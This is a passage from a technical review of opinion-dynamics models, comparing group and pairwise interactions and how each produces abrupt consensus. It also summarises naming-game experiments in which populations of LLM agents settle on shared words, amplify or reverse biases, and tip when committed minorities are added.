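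Horstmeyer and Kuehn (2019), in *An adaptive voter model on simplicial complexes*, added peer pressure to this model. If a disagreeing pair belongs to a shaded triangle, the triangle's majority persuades the third member with some probability. They simulated networks of 500 people with an average of eight links each, and raised this probability in steps from 0 to 0.75.

The transition between takeover and break-up remained, and peer pressure sped up the approach to both outcomes. But it also moved the transition to lower rewiring rates, so some populations that would otherwise have reached one opinion broke up instead. A mixed triangle contains two disagreeing links. Both disappear if the majority converts the lone dissenter, but two remain if the dissenter converts someone. Peer pressure therefore removes disagreeing links faster, and the two camps can separate before either has time to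 take over.

Peer pressure in triangles also made majorities tend to grow. A majority of 60 to 40 grew on average, whereas with pairs alone m wandered at random and a majority had no tendency to grow. *Competition between group interactions and nonlinearity in voter dynamics on hypergraphs* similarly reports faster consensus in a group-based voter model than in the standard one. Both findings concern only speed, so neither is evidence of a jump.

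### Groups that remove a transition

*Bounded-confidence* models assume that people only listen to opinions close to their own. In the best known, the Deffuant model, opinions lie between 0 and 1, and two people who meet move closer together if their opinions differ by less than a confidence threshold ε. The parameter of interest is ε, which measures tolerance. *The critical value of the Deffuant model equals one half* sets out to prove that, when people interact in pairs on a fixed network, the population reaches global consensus if ε is above one half, while different opinions coexist if it is below.

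For group discussions, the rule needs a new definition of "close enough". One option is to let a group agree only if its two most extreme members differ by less than ε. Large groups then seldom agree. If opinions are random and ε is 0.3, two people are close enough 51 per cent of the time, four people 8 per cent and six people 1 per cent.

*Higher order interactions destroy phase transitions in Deffuant opinion dynamics model* (Schawe and Hernández, 2022) studies the Deffuant model with fixed groups. According to *Group adaptation drives opinion dynamics in higher-order networks* (Agostinelli, Mancastroppa and Barrat, 2026), the pairwise model changes sharply from two camps to consensus as ε rises, and this transition disappears once the fixed groups are large enough. Group interaction here makes an abrupt change gradual, the opposite of its effect in the contagion model.

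A different definition of closeness can remove the threshold. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Hypergraphs* (2021) proves that if every possible group can meet, the initial opinions are bounded and there are enough people, the population is almost certain to reach consensus at any level of tolerance. This result depends on large groups. Agostinelli and colleagues, who also tried this model's criterion, explain that it uses the variance of opinions in a group, so members with intermediate views can act as mediators. Nine people at 0.5 and one at 1.0 have a range of 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.15. A rule based on the range may therefore stop this group from agreeing when a rule based on variance would let the nine draw in the tenth.

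In their main model, Agostinelli and colleagues kept the stricter rule but let groups change. If the opinions in a group span less than ε, all its members adopt the group's average opinion. Otherwise the group splits into like-minded subgroups, which may then merge with other groups regardless of their opinions. The simulations used up to 5,000 people, initially in groups of two, four or six.

The sharp transition reappeared. Starting from groups of four, the population split into two camps of nearly half each at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4 almost everyone agreed on an opinion near 0.5, apart from a few isolated extremists, and at 0.6 everyone agreed. With larger initial groups, the transition occurred at a higher ε, so the population stayed polarised over a wider range of tolerance. Under the variance rule, consensus began at a lower ε that hardly depended on initial group size.

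Agostinelli and colleagues point to a parallel in recent work on contagion, where adaptive behaviour also dampens the effects of groups. Groups create a jump in contagion and remove one in the Deffuant model, and adaptive behaviour undoes both effects. In both cases, people who can leave a group and join another behave much as they would if they met only in pairs.

### Sudden change from pairs alone

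Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2023), in *Modeling Explosive Opinion Depolarization in Interdependent Topics*, found abrupt consensus in a model with no groups at all. Their *social compass model* covers two topics at once. A person's views on both become a direction on a compass, θ_i, and their conviction c_i is the distance from the centre. Directions change according to

dθ_i/dt = c_i sin(φ_i − θ_i) + (J/N) Σ sin(θ_j − θ_i).

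The first term pulls each person back to their initial direction φ_i, more strongly if they have more conviction. The second pulls them towards everyone else with strength J. Every other person contributes to it separately, so the influence is pairwise.

As J rises, a polarised population moves to consensus, and the kind of transition depends on how the two topics are related. If they are perfectly correlated, so that knowing a person's view on one reveals their view on the other, the population starts as two opposite camps and comes together smoothly. If they are uncorrelated, it starts as four camps, and with strong enough convictions the transition is explosive and shows hysteresis. Agreement is measured from 0, when the directions of people's opinions cancel out, to 1, when they are identical. With four evenly spaced camps and everyone at the maximum conviction of 1, it jumps from 0 to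 about 0.9 at J = 2.

Ojer and colleagues also took starting opinions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The transition was smooth for two correlated topics, the role of religion in daily life and whether businesses may refuse to serve same-sex couples. It was explosive for two uncorrelated topics, birthright citizenship and sending troops to fight Islamic militants. They still assumed how people influence each other, so this isn't evidence that American opinion would shift abruptly.

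In *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception*, Qian and Asllani (2025) get a jump from how a person perceives a single neighbour. In their model, x_j is the degree to which person j has adopted a new opinion, and j's influence is proportional to x_j(1 + αx_j). With α = 1.2, a neighbour who is 40 per cent committed has about 2.4 times the influence of one who is 20 per cent committed. The influences of different neighbours add up.

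In a network where everyone has a similar number of contacts, the average take-up x then follows approximately

dx/dt = −γx + κx(1 − x)(1 + αx),

where γ is the rate of return to the old opinion and κ the strength of contact. Dividing by γ gives exactly the equation of the triangle model, with λ = κ/γ and λ_Δ = ακ/γ. In simulations on a network of 90 people in three communities, take-up changed smoothly as γ varied when α was 0, 0.8 or 1, but jumped, with hysteresis, at 1.1 and 1.2. Near the smooth transition, the new opinion was concentrated in one community, which left the network divided. At α = 2 it took over all three.

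### What makes a transition abrupt

Group interaction is neither necessary nor sufficient for abrupt consensus. The change is abrupt only if the old state stays stable after a distant alternative has also become stable, and this depends on several features of the model.

One difference between the models is whether a side's power to recruit grows faster than its support. It does in the triangle models and the asymmetric-perception model, but not in the model of Pérez-Martínez and colleagues, at least near neutrality. For small x, tanh x is almost equal to x, so a triangle's pull is about half the sum of its members' pulls. Groups therefore act like pairs near the point where neutral consensus ends, which is why that transition is smooth.

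Resistance to change, such as the convictions in the social compass model, also matters. In a survey of earlier results, *Discontinuous phase transitions in the q-voter model with generalized anticonformity* lists inertia among the features that favour jumps, along with more possible opinions, more connections, and traits that agents redraw at random over time rather than keep fixed.

Randomness in people's choices can smooth a transition or be necessary for an abrupt one. Spontaneous commitment smooths the transition in the model of March-Pons and colleagues. In the q-voter model, where a person conforms when a small sampled group is unanimous, earlier studies found jumps only if people sometimes acted independently.

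The same groups can have opposite effects depending on whether they are sparse or dense, whether people can leave them, and whether one extremist can block agreement. These causes would be hard to separate in an experiment on LLM agents that records only the average opinion. The triangle model and the asymmetric-perception model would be especially hard to tell apart, because their averages follow the same equation even though only one contains groups.

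## When a group effect can be rewritten as effects between pairs

Three agents in one meeting may influence each other exactly as they would in separate one-on-one conversations. That depends on how each agent combines the others' opinions, and researchers disagree about which ways of combining them count as pairwise.

### Simple averaging produces no group effect

Neuhäuser, Mellor and Lambiotte (2019), in *Multi-body Interactions and Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Networked Systems*, studied agents whose opinions are numbers and who meet only in threes. In the simplest version, agent i moves towards its colleagues j and k at a rate

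(x_j − x_i) + (x_k − x_i).

Suppose agent i is at 0. If both colleagues are at 1, the pull on i is 2. If one is at 1 and the other at 0, the pull is 1, and if both are at 0 there is none. Since 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, the rule passes the additivity test from the first section, and two private conversations could replace the meeting. If i and j also meet in another group with a fourth agent l, the total pull on i is 2x_j + x_k + x_l − 4x_i, so j counts twice. Any system of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary network in which a link's weight is the number of triangles containing it. *Modelling Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Hypergraphs* (Sahasrabuddhe, Neuhäuser and Lambiotte, 2020) extends the result to groups of any size.

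A group effect appears if the strength of the pull depends on whether the colleagues agree with each other. Neuhäuser et al. multiply the pull by exp(λ|x_j − x_k|). With λ = −1, two colleagues who agree pull at full strength, but two who are one unit apart pull at 37 per cent of it. The pull on agent i, still at 0, is now 2 if both colleagues are at 1, and 0.37 if one is at 1 and the other at 0. The test fails because 0 + 2 does not equal 0.37 + 0.37.

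This changes where the group ends up. Suppose two of the three agents start at 0 and the third at 1. Under the linear rule, their average stays at 0.33, where they eventually agree. Under the nonlinear rule, the lone dissenter faces two agents who agree, while each of the others faces a divided pair and moves more slowly. Solving the equations gives a consensus at about 0.24, closer to the majority. In simulations of 100 fully connected agents, 80 of them starting at 0, Neuhäuser and colleagues also saw the average drift towards the majority. It drifted towards the middle when λ was positive, which gave disagreeing pairs more influence.

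Nonlinearity is necessary for a group effect but not sufficient. If each colleague's pull levels off as that colleague becomes more extreme, the rule is nonlinear, but the total effect may still be the sum of the separate pulls. For a group effect, the nonlinearity has to act on several colleagues' opinions together.

### Replacing a group with one colleague to copy

*Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions*, by Llabrés, Toral, San Miguel and Vazquez, shows how to rewrite group effects exactly as effects between pairs when agents have only two possible opinions. In their *social impact models*, one agent at a time consults one of its groups, chosen at random, and switches opinion with probability f(φ), where φ is the share of the group's other members who disagree with the agent. Llabrés and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the agent picking one neighbour and copying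 that neighbour's opinion, given the right probability of picking each neighbour.

To find those chances, suppose a group has d members besides the agent, and n of them disagree with it. Each disagreeing member gets a chance f(n/d)/n of being copied, and each agreeing member gets a chance [1 − f(n/d)]/(d − n). The agent's total chance of copying someone who disagrees is then f(n/d), the same as its chance of switching in the original model. If the agent is in several groups, each neighbour's chance is averaged over those groups, counting zero for any group the neighbour is not in.

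If f(φ) = φ, every member of a group has the same chance, 1/d, of being copied, whatever anyone's opinion. For example, an agent that meets j alone, k alone, and k and l together copies j with probability 1/3, k with probability 1/2 and l with probability 1/6. These probabilities never change, so the groups reduce to a network with fixed weights.

With f(φ) = φ², the weights depend on the current opinions. If an agent has two colleagues in a single group and one of them disagrees, the agent switches with probability ¼. It therefore copies the dissenting colleague 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. If both disagree, the agent always switches, and each colleague has a 50 per cent chance of being copied. A dissenting colleague's influence therefore doubles when the other colleague also disagrees with the agent.

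The translation works only if f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, meaning that an agent never changes its opinion when the rest of the group shares it and always changes it when the rest all disagree. LLM agents may not always behave this way. Llabrés and colleagues also point out that their copying model updates one agent at a time, so it cannot exactly match a group whose members all update together, as they do in many debates.

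In simulations with f(φ) = φ, Llabrés and colleagues found that even the weights made no visible difference to the time to consensus or the level of disagreement before it. An ordinary voter model that treated all neighbours equally gave the same results. With f(φ) = φ², group size did affect the time to consensus. Large, densely connected populations took about twice as long to reach consensus when agents interacted in groups of three as when they interacted in very large groups. A network model that applied the quadratic rule to all of an agent's neighbours at once predicted the level of disagreement well when agents had many contacts, but predicted the time to consensus less accurately.

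How much of the group structure a model can discard depends on the shape of f. According to *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs* (Cozzo, 2026), a linear rule requires only one fixed weight per neighbour. A quadratic rule also requires how often each pair of neighbours appears in the same group, adjusted for group size, but nothing about sets of three or more, even if the groups have 50 members. Cozzo proves that this information is both necessary and sufficient if the reduced model has to work for every rule of that degree. Threshold rules generally require much more information.

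### Whether changing weights are still pairwise

Llabrés et al. call their translated model pairwise because, once an agent has picked a neighbour, the outcome depends only on the two of them. But under the quadratic rule, the probability that an agent copies a dissenting colleague is 25 or 50 per cent, depending on the other colleague's opinion. The third agent therefore still has an influence, but on the choice of whom to copy rather than on the copying itself.

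Rommens and colleagues call this a relocation of the grouping. They define the *interaction order* of a rule as the largest number of variables that must act jointly, however one splits the rule into a sum of terms. They prove that this number is the same in every exact representation of the same dynamics, so switching from a hypergraph to a network can't lower it. Neuhäuser and colleagues had already argued similarly that, although they could write the nonlinear version of their own model as a network with changing weights, the changes reflected "genuine three-body interactions".

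According to Cozzo, Peixoto and colleagues argue that hypergraphs are not needed to express any dependence on groups, because it can be included in the rule for how an agent responds to its neighbours. Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics*, accepts that sufficiently general rules can reproduce the dynamics, but objects that the network itself no longer records who met with whom.

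In an example from Rommens and colleagues, four agents hold either one meeting of four or four meetings of three. The same six pairs are in contact either way. Suppose an agent adopts a behaviour when everyone else in at least one of its meetings has adopted it. Two adopters are then enough to recruit a third agent in the meetings of three, but not in the meeting of four. A drawing of the pairs doesn't show this difference, so the rule applied to the pairs has to contain it.

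Even when the weights are fixed, an experimenter may not be able to predict from them what happens when a meeting is cancelled. In the earlier example, the agent copied j, k and l with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Cancelling the meeting with k and l changes these to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which can't be worked out from the original weights alone.

The first section defined influence as pairwise if it does not depend on who else is present or what they think, so the weights have to be fixed. By this definition, the linear social impact model is reducible and the quadratic one is not, even though the quadratic model's translation into pairwise effects is exact and useful for calculation. The definition does not settle the wider dispute about reducibility. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, recommends that any claim of reducibility state which simpler models are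 allowed, what they must reproduce and how closely. He argues that reproducing a jump is much easier than reproducing the rule that caused it.

### One rule, two scales

The answer also depends on the scale, as the first section noted. In the *Ising model*, the physicist's standard model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, and the energy is a sum of contributions from pairs of atoms. This makes an atom's log-odds of pointing up a sum too, with one contribution from each neighbour. An unbiased LLM agent that followed the same rule with three colleagues might respond like this:

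| Colleagues supporting A | Log-odds of choosing A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | +1 | 73% |
| 3 | +3 | 95% |

Each additional supporter raises the log-odds by 2. This raises the probability by 46 percentage points if the other two colleagues are divided, but by 22 if they both back A or both back B. The influence looks like a group effect in probabilities even though it is pairwise in log-odds.

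Rommens and colleagues count a sum of separate influences as additive, but not a function applied to that sum. By this criterion, the probabilities in the table show a group interaction. Pérez-Reche defines interaction order by the energy or, for statistical dependence, by the logarithm of the probability of the whole configuration. The Ising model is pairwise under both of these definitions. A similar difference in definitions explains why Neuhäuser and colleagues describe threshold models as accumulations of independent pairwise influences, while Rommens and colleagues say that a threshold couples those influences jointly.

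The scale cannot be chosen freely after seeing the data. For the agent that changes its mind if exactly one of two colleagues objects, we could score an objection from the first colleague as 1 and from the second as 2, then add the scores. The agent changes its mind at totals of 1 and 2 but not at 0 or 3, so its response is a function of the sum. Rommens and colleagues show that this method works for any rule with a finite number of inputs, so we can't learn from it how the agent combines opinions.

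Log-odds are a reasonable choice for language models, which score each possible next token and then convert the scores into probabilities. If the answer is a single token, the log-odds of A against B are the difference between two scores, divided by the sampling temperature. Changing the temperature rescales the log-odds, but an additive rule stays additive. If we used probabilities instead, the apparent group effect in the table would change with the temperature. The argument is weaker for agents that write out their reasoning before answering, because the final probability then averages over many possible chains of reasoning.

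### When a group effect makes consensus jump

The following test for groups with two symmetric opinions does not come from a published source, but it uses standard methods and closely resembles published work. It assumes a large group in which every agent sees everyone's opinion, has no bias and ignores its own previous answer.

Symmetry limits how such an agent can respond. Swapping the labels A and B must reverse the sign of its log-odds, so a formula for the log-odds in terms of the collective opinion m can contain m and m³ but not m². The simplest version with a group effect is

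log-odds of A = 2(K₂m + K₄m³).

The subscripts give the number of agents involved, so K₂ here measures pairwise influence and equals the conformity strength β. K₄ measures the joint influence of three colleagues on a fourth agent. If each opinion is +1 or −1, the product of three colleagues' opinions, averaged over all trios, is about m³.

Under these assumptions, two colleagues cannot produce a group effect. If they disagree, swapping the labels A and B is the same as swapping the colleagues, so the agent's chances of choosing A in the two mixed cases must add up to 100 per cent. Its chances of choosing A when both back A and when both back B also add up to 100 per cent, so the additivity test always passes. The quadratic copying rule avoids this result because the agent's response depends on its own current opinion.

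The group is at rest when m reproduces itself:

m = tanh(K₂m + K₄m³).

Solving for K₂ shows what happens as pairwise influence grows. Writing artanh for the inverse of tanh, any resting state other than an even split must satisfy

K₂ = artanh(m)/m − K₄m² = 1 + (⅓ − K₄)m² + m⁴/5 + m⁶/7 + …

If K₄ is ⅓ or less, the right-hand side starts at 1 and rises with m, which gives the smooth onset described in the first section. If K₄ is above ⅓, the right-hand side falls before it rises, so a large majority can persist while K₂ is still below 1. When K₂ passes 1, the even split becomes unstable and the group has to jump to a large majority, because there is no small one to move to.

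With K₄ = 0.8 and K₂ = 0.9, for example, the group has stable states at m = 0 and at about ±0.85, separated by critical values near ±0.5. A group that starts with 70 per cent support for A drifts back to an even split, while one that starts with 80 per cent climbs to about 93. If K₂ rises slowly from a low value, an evenly split group stays split until K₂ reaches 1, then jumps to a majority with |m| of about 0.90. If K₂ then falls, the majority lasts until K₂ is about 0.85, where |m| drops from roughly 0.72 to zero.

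So a group effect does not guarantee a jump. When K₄ is between 0 and ⅓, the agent's log-odds curve upwards as the majority grows, but consensus still emerges smoothly. At K₄ = ⅓, the group effect is just strong enough to cancel the flattening of the probability curve. Influence among larger sets of agents would add terms in m⁵ and higher powers, which could produce a jump even with K₄ below ⅓.

Two published models behave similarly. In a model of coupled oscillators that Pérez-Reche reviews, interactions among three and four oscillators act like a pairwise coupling that grows with the square of the synchrony already achieved. Synchronisation becomes abrupt when the combined strength of these group interactions exceeds the pairwise strength. In *Collective decision-making dynamics in hypernetworks*, Fontan and Zhang (2025) found that with pairs alone, a decision emerges continuously when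 the strength of influence passes 1. Adding triangles creates a range in which deadlock and a decision are both stable. Their triangle term multiplies two colleagues' opinions, so it is positive whether both favour A or both favour B. Groups of three can have an effect in this model because the term breaks the symmetry between the two sides.

### Reversing a bias gives a jump with pairs alone

The first section showed that a purely pairwise group can switch sides abruptly, with hysteresis, as its bias changes. To find the bias required, we can solve the same equation, m = tanh[β(m + h)], for h, which gives h = artanh(m)/β − m. The existing majority disappears where this curve turns back on itself, at m² = 1 − 1/β. A group that favours B therefore switches to A when the bias towards A reaches about 0.05 at β = 1.2, 0.14 at β = 1.5 and, as given earlier, 0.27 at β = 2. If β is 1 or less, the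 group follows the bias smoothly.

None of this involves K₄, so if an experiment varies the framing of a question or the number of stubborn agents, a jump with hysteresis is not by itself evidence of group interaction.

### Measuring the curvature

Measuring how a single agent responds to majorities of different sizes is more informative. An experimenter can show the agent a fixed number of colleagues, vary the number m who support A, and plot the log-odds that the agent answers A against m. A straight line means the colleagues' influences add up. If the curve gets steeper towards unanimity, colleagues who agree reinforce one another, and if it flattens, they are partly redundant.

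With eight colleagues and K₂ = 0.9, a purely pairwise agent and one with K₄ = 0.8 would respond as follows:

| Colleagues supporting A | Pairwise: log-odds (probability) | With group effect: log-odds (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 5 | 0.45 (61%) | 0.48 (62%) |
| 6 | 0.90 (71%) | 1.10 (75%) |
| 7 | 1.35 (79%) | 2.03 (88%) |
| 8 | 1.80 (86%) | 3.40 (97%) |

The two agents are almost impossible to tell apart near an even split, although one belongs to a group that can jump and the other doesn't. They are easier to tell apart when the majority is large, but measuring their responses then takes more trials. If an agent chooses A 97 per cent of the time, 100 answers contain only about three for B, and the standard error of the log-odds is around 0.6. If all the answers are the same, the log-odds can't be calculated. Reading the model's token probabilities avoids this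 problem where the provider makes them available.

Pooling different questions can create a false group effect. Suppose an agent has only pairwise interactions, with K₂ = 1, but half of the questions add 2 to its log-odds of choosing A and the other half subtract 2. Averaged over all the questions, its probability of choosing A is 61 per cent at m = 0.5 and 74 per cent at m = 1. These correspond to log-odds of 0.45 and 1.05, so the pooled curve gets steeper even though each question gives a straight line. Pérez-Reche explains that leaving out a variable that affects several parts of a system can make group interactions appear where none exist. The curve therefore has to be measured separately for each question, and with the labels A and B swapped to detect any preference for a label.

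The tanh curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to LLM agents is a straight line in log-odds, so a good fit counts against a strong group effect in their setting. A clear curve in log-odds would show only that an agent combines the opinions it reads in a non-additive way. It would not show whether it matters that those opinions come from one meeting rather than several, which Gu, Cao and Zhu tested.

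## LLM agents that meet only in pairs: the naming game

If a population of LLM agents locks in to one answer only because agents meet in groups of three or more, lock-in should disappear when they meet only in pairs. The *naming game* comes close to testing this. Its agents never meet in groups and, unlike the agents of De Marzo and colleagues, who learn everyone's opinion, they never see what the whole population is doing.

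### How the game works

The naming game began as a model of how a shared vocabulary can arise with nobody in charge. In the standard version, each agent keeps a list of words for some object. A random speaker says one of its words to a random hearer. If the hearer knows the word, both delete every other word from their lists. If not, the hearer adds it. After enough of these exchanges, the population settles on a single word.

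Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with language models and changed the rules slightly:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each privately chooses a word from the same pool, which its prompt lists in random order.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
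4. Each agent's prompt then records both words and the result, and drops anything older than the last five meetings.

The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks what Player 1 should choose to maximise its own points. It never mentions a population, although the five remembered partners are usually different agents.

### Shared words, and a favourite that nobody started with

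Populations of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on one letter with all four models tested, and did so within about 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from the whole alphabet also reached consensus.

Agreement alone is not very surprising here because, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, payoffs that reward matching are known to produce conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, add that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game in which the best move is to repeat a successful choice. But that knowledge doesn't determine which letter an agent chooses, and it can't explain why a population would abandon a letter that has been working.

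Agents with empty memories chose Q and M about equally often when those were the only options. Yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. It won 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced Llama 3.1's preference for M to the way agents respond to mixed memories. After one meeting, an agent almost always repeated its word if it had matched and switched to its partner's word if it hadn't. M's share across the population was still about half at that point, and the asymmetry appeared at the third choice. An agent that had said M to a partner who said Q, and then Q to a partner who said M, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. Agents with the opposite history went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M's share rose to 56 per cent,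 and from then on agents met M more often and matched more often when they used it.

A test of a single agent with an empty memory would miss this bias entirely.

### Overturning a settled word

To see how firmly a population holds its word, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents that always said the other. With too few committed agents, the population settled into a mixture. With enough of them, everyone switched. The number needed varied a lot:

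| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The number of committed agents controls this sudden change. Most of these populations are bistable. The exception is Llama 3.1, whose consensus on Q gives way to M even without committed agents.

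Populations of 24 or 48 can only show a crossover, and each figure comes from ten runs or fewer. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) later estimated the tipping points for 10,000 agents from the recorded response probabilities of four models and eleven pairs of words. When any agent could meet any other, overturning the favoured word required a median of 17 per cent of the population with GPT-4o and 44 per cent with QwQ-32B; the other two models fell in between. Overturning the less favoured word required between 0.2 per cent with Llama 3.1 and 26 per cent with Phi-4.

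### Three ways a population can depart from its members' leanings

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the population. They tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and each population consisted of copies of a single model. The agents chose between words in eleven pairs that carry social meaning, such as man and woman or old and young. Querying a model at every meeting would be too slow in a large population, so the researchers recorded its response to each of the 1,365 memories an agent can have and ran the simulations from those records. Smaller runs with live models gave closely matching results.

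In populations of 24, interaction had three different effects on the agents' initial leanings:

- **It amplified some.** Llama and GPT agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" on their first choice, and their populations settled on it more often than that leaning alone would suggest.
- **It created some.** Agents of the same two models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
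- **It reversed some.** The agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their populations favoured "gay".

The standard naming game produces only the first effect, even when its agents have a fixed bias. The other two effects depend on how a model's preference changes with what it remembers, so they differ between models. Agents of all four models started with nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT and Llama settled on "his".

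In this game, an agent's leaning is only the first choice it makes, when its memory is empty. By the time a population settles on "gay", its agents remember mostly that word, and each would choose it to earn points. The population has moved away from its members' initial preferences, but no agent is holding out against the majority.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents could send short justifications with their words. Interaction still created biases in neutral agents, and these strengthened in larger populations, but reversal needs further testing.

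### Why size matters

In every case where populations could reach consensus, the winning option was more predictable in larger populations. With GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and virtually all with 1,000. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

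As in Galam's majority model, chance can outweigh a slight leaning in a small group but averages out in a large one. If each agent independently picks A with probability 55 per cent and the majority choice wins, A wins 63 per cent of the time with 11 agents, 84 per cent with 101 and 99.9 per cent with 1,001.

In the naming game, small populations often settle within a few rounds on whichever word gets ahead early, which tends to reflect the agents' first choices. Larger populations stay mixed for longer, so the agents' responses to mixed memories have more influence on the outcome. Population size can therefore change which word usually wins, as well as how often it wins. In Llama populations, the winner switched from "straight" to "gay" only when there were at least six agents.

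For a very large population, Flint and colleagues derive an equation for x_k, the share of agents with memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The product x_i x_j is the chance that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent has memory k afterwards. The negative term accounts for agents whose memories change. The equation is deterministic and all agents start with empty memories, so every run follows the same path to the same word. For most models and word pairs, either only consensus on the favoured word is stable, or consensus on either word is stable but the path from empty memories leads to the favoured one. In a finite population, chance pushes each run off this path, and a small population may stray far enough to settle on the other word.

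The probability that "African" wins rises steadily with the number of agents, so the threshold size does not mark an abrupt transition in the earlier sense. "Certain" means that exceptions are too rare to appear in the simulations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* concludes from the same results that the shared word stops being a norm above the threshold size, because by its criteria a regularity is a norm only if repeated runs can produce different regularities.

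### Large populations that never agreed

Two word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", did not fit the pattern. Small Llama populations could agree on one word from each pair, but large ones stayed mixed even though the payoffs rewarded matching. The equation also explains these exceptions. For "less"/"more", consensus on either word is unstable, so a few stray uses of the other word multiply and pull the population back into a mixture. For "old"/"young", one consensus is unstable and the other is almost exactly on the boundary between stable and unstable.

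Passaro and colleagues found that restricting who meets whom can help large populations agree on one of these word pairs. When any agent could meet any other, Llama agents did not reach consensus on "young" or "old" in any run with 1,000 or more agents. When each agent kept the same four neighbours throughout, they reached consensus in every run. Reshuffling the neighbours before each meeting removed the effect. For "more" and "less", fixed neighbours led to consensus in only 10 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, and in none with more.

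Fixed neighbours can also change which word wins. In large GPT populations, "she" always beat "he" when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" usually won when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Every meeting was still between two agents, so contact patterns alone can change the outcome.

### What pairs can do without groups

These experiments show that group meetings aren't necessary for lock-in, for a sudden switch once a committed minority grows large enough, or for an outcome that agents initially disfavour. None of them includes a comparable condition in which agents meet in threes, so we can't tell how much groups would add. The agents were also rewarded for giving the same answer. Agents in a debate usually have no such incentive, so these tipping points may not carry over.

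Neither "her" nor "his" is the right answer, so none of this is false consensus. Flint and colleagues call their effects "collective misalignment", but they say the term means a mismatch between individual and collective preferences within the task, not a departure from human values.

### Whether memory turns pairs into groups

An agent that remembers five partners can combine what they said, so several partners can jointly influence its choice even when agents meet only in pairs. This objection is serious because the game might barely work without memory of more than one meeting. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept their word if it matched their partner's and adopted their partner's word if it didn't. If agents remembered only their latest meeting and always followed this rule, two agents who disagreed would swap words, and the number using each word would never change.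 Agreement therefore has to come from exceptions to the rule or from older memories.

Memory can also affect the whole population much as group interactions do. If a share p of all choices are A and partners are random, the chance that an agent's last five partners all said A is p⁵. If agents responded only when all five said A, A would spread slowly at first and then much faster, as it does in the contagion model because of the ρ² term for triangles.

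Data published by Flint Ashery and colleagues can be used to test whether the effects of two remembered partners are additive. The data list the choice probabilities of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning for every possible memory of two meetings, where the words are two random strings, here called A and B. An agent that said A both times chooses B next with probability 39 per cent if neither partner said B, 54 per cent if only the first did, and 55 per cent if only the second did. Adding these effects, in either probabilities or log-odds, predicts about 70 per cent when both partners said B, but the actual figure is 63 per cent. For the other three combinations of the agent's own words, the probability is also below the additive prediction, though in one case only barely.

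By the definition used here, that is a group effect, spread over two meetings. But the second partner's word partly repeats the first's, whereas the jumps in the opinion models came from colleagues who reinforced each other. The check was also run on only one pair of strings, and on a model without the instruction tuning that the agents in the game had.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, give some evidence that influence is closer to additive. They ran the game with Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 16 agents with three neighbours each and memories of two, five or ten meetings. *Fictitious play*, in which an agent responds to how often its recent partners used each word, described the choices better than a rule based on the agent's own past rewards. In their version, a word that makes up a share b of remembered partners' choices scores 150b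 − 50, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference between the two scores divided by a constant. In a memory of five, each partner who said A therefore adds the same amount to A's score, whatever the other four said. The better fit doesn't prove that influence is additive, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test rules in which particular combinations of partners matter. Longer memories left more competing words in use.

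The agents may not distinguish several partners from one. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the researchers asked models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a population. Every response from every model tested described a two-player game. An agent that remembers five partners saying M may therefore treat them as one partner saying M five times. If the partners' words reinforce one another, the cause is how the model reads a sequence of moves, not pressure from several partners it knows to agree.

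## LLM agents that see everyone's opinion: majority-following and tipping points

In the naming game, an agent knows only what its last few partners said, whereas in other experiments each agent reads the current opinion of every other member of its group. The latter experiments have produced the clearest abrupt changes so far in groups of language models, but the agents respond so simply that pairwise influence is enough to explain the changes.

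### One number for majority-following

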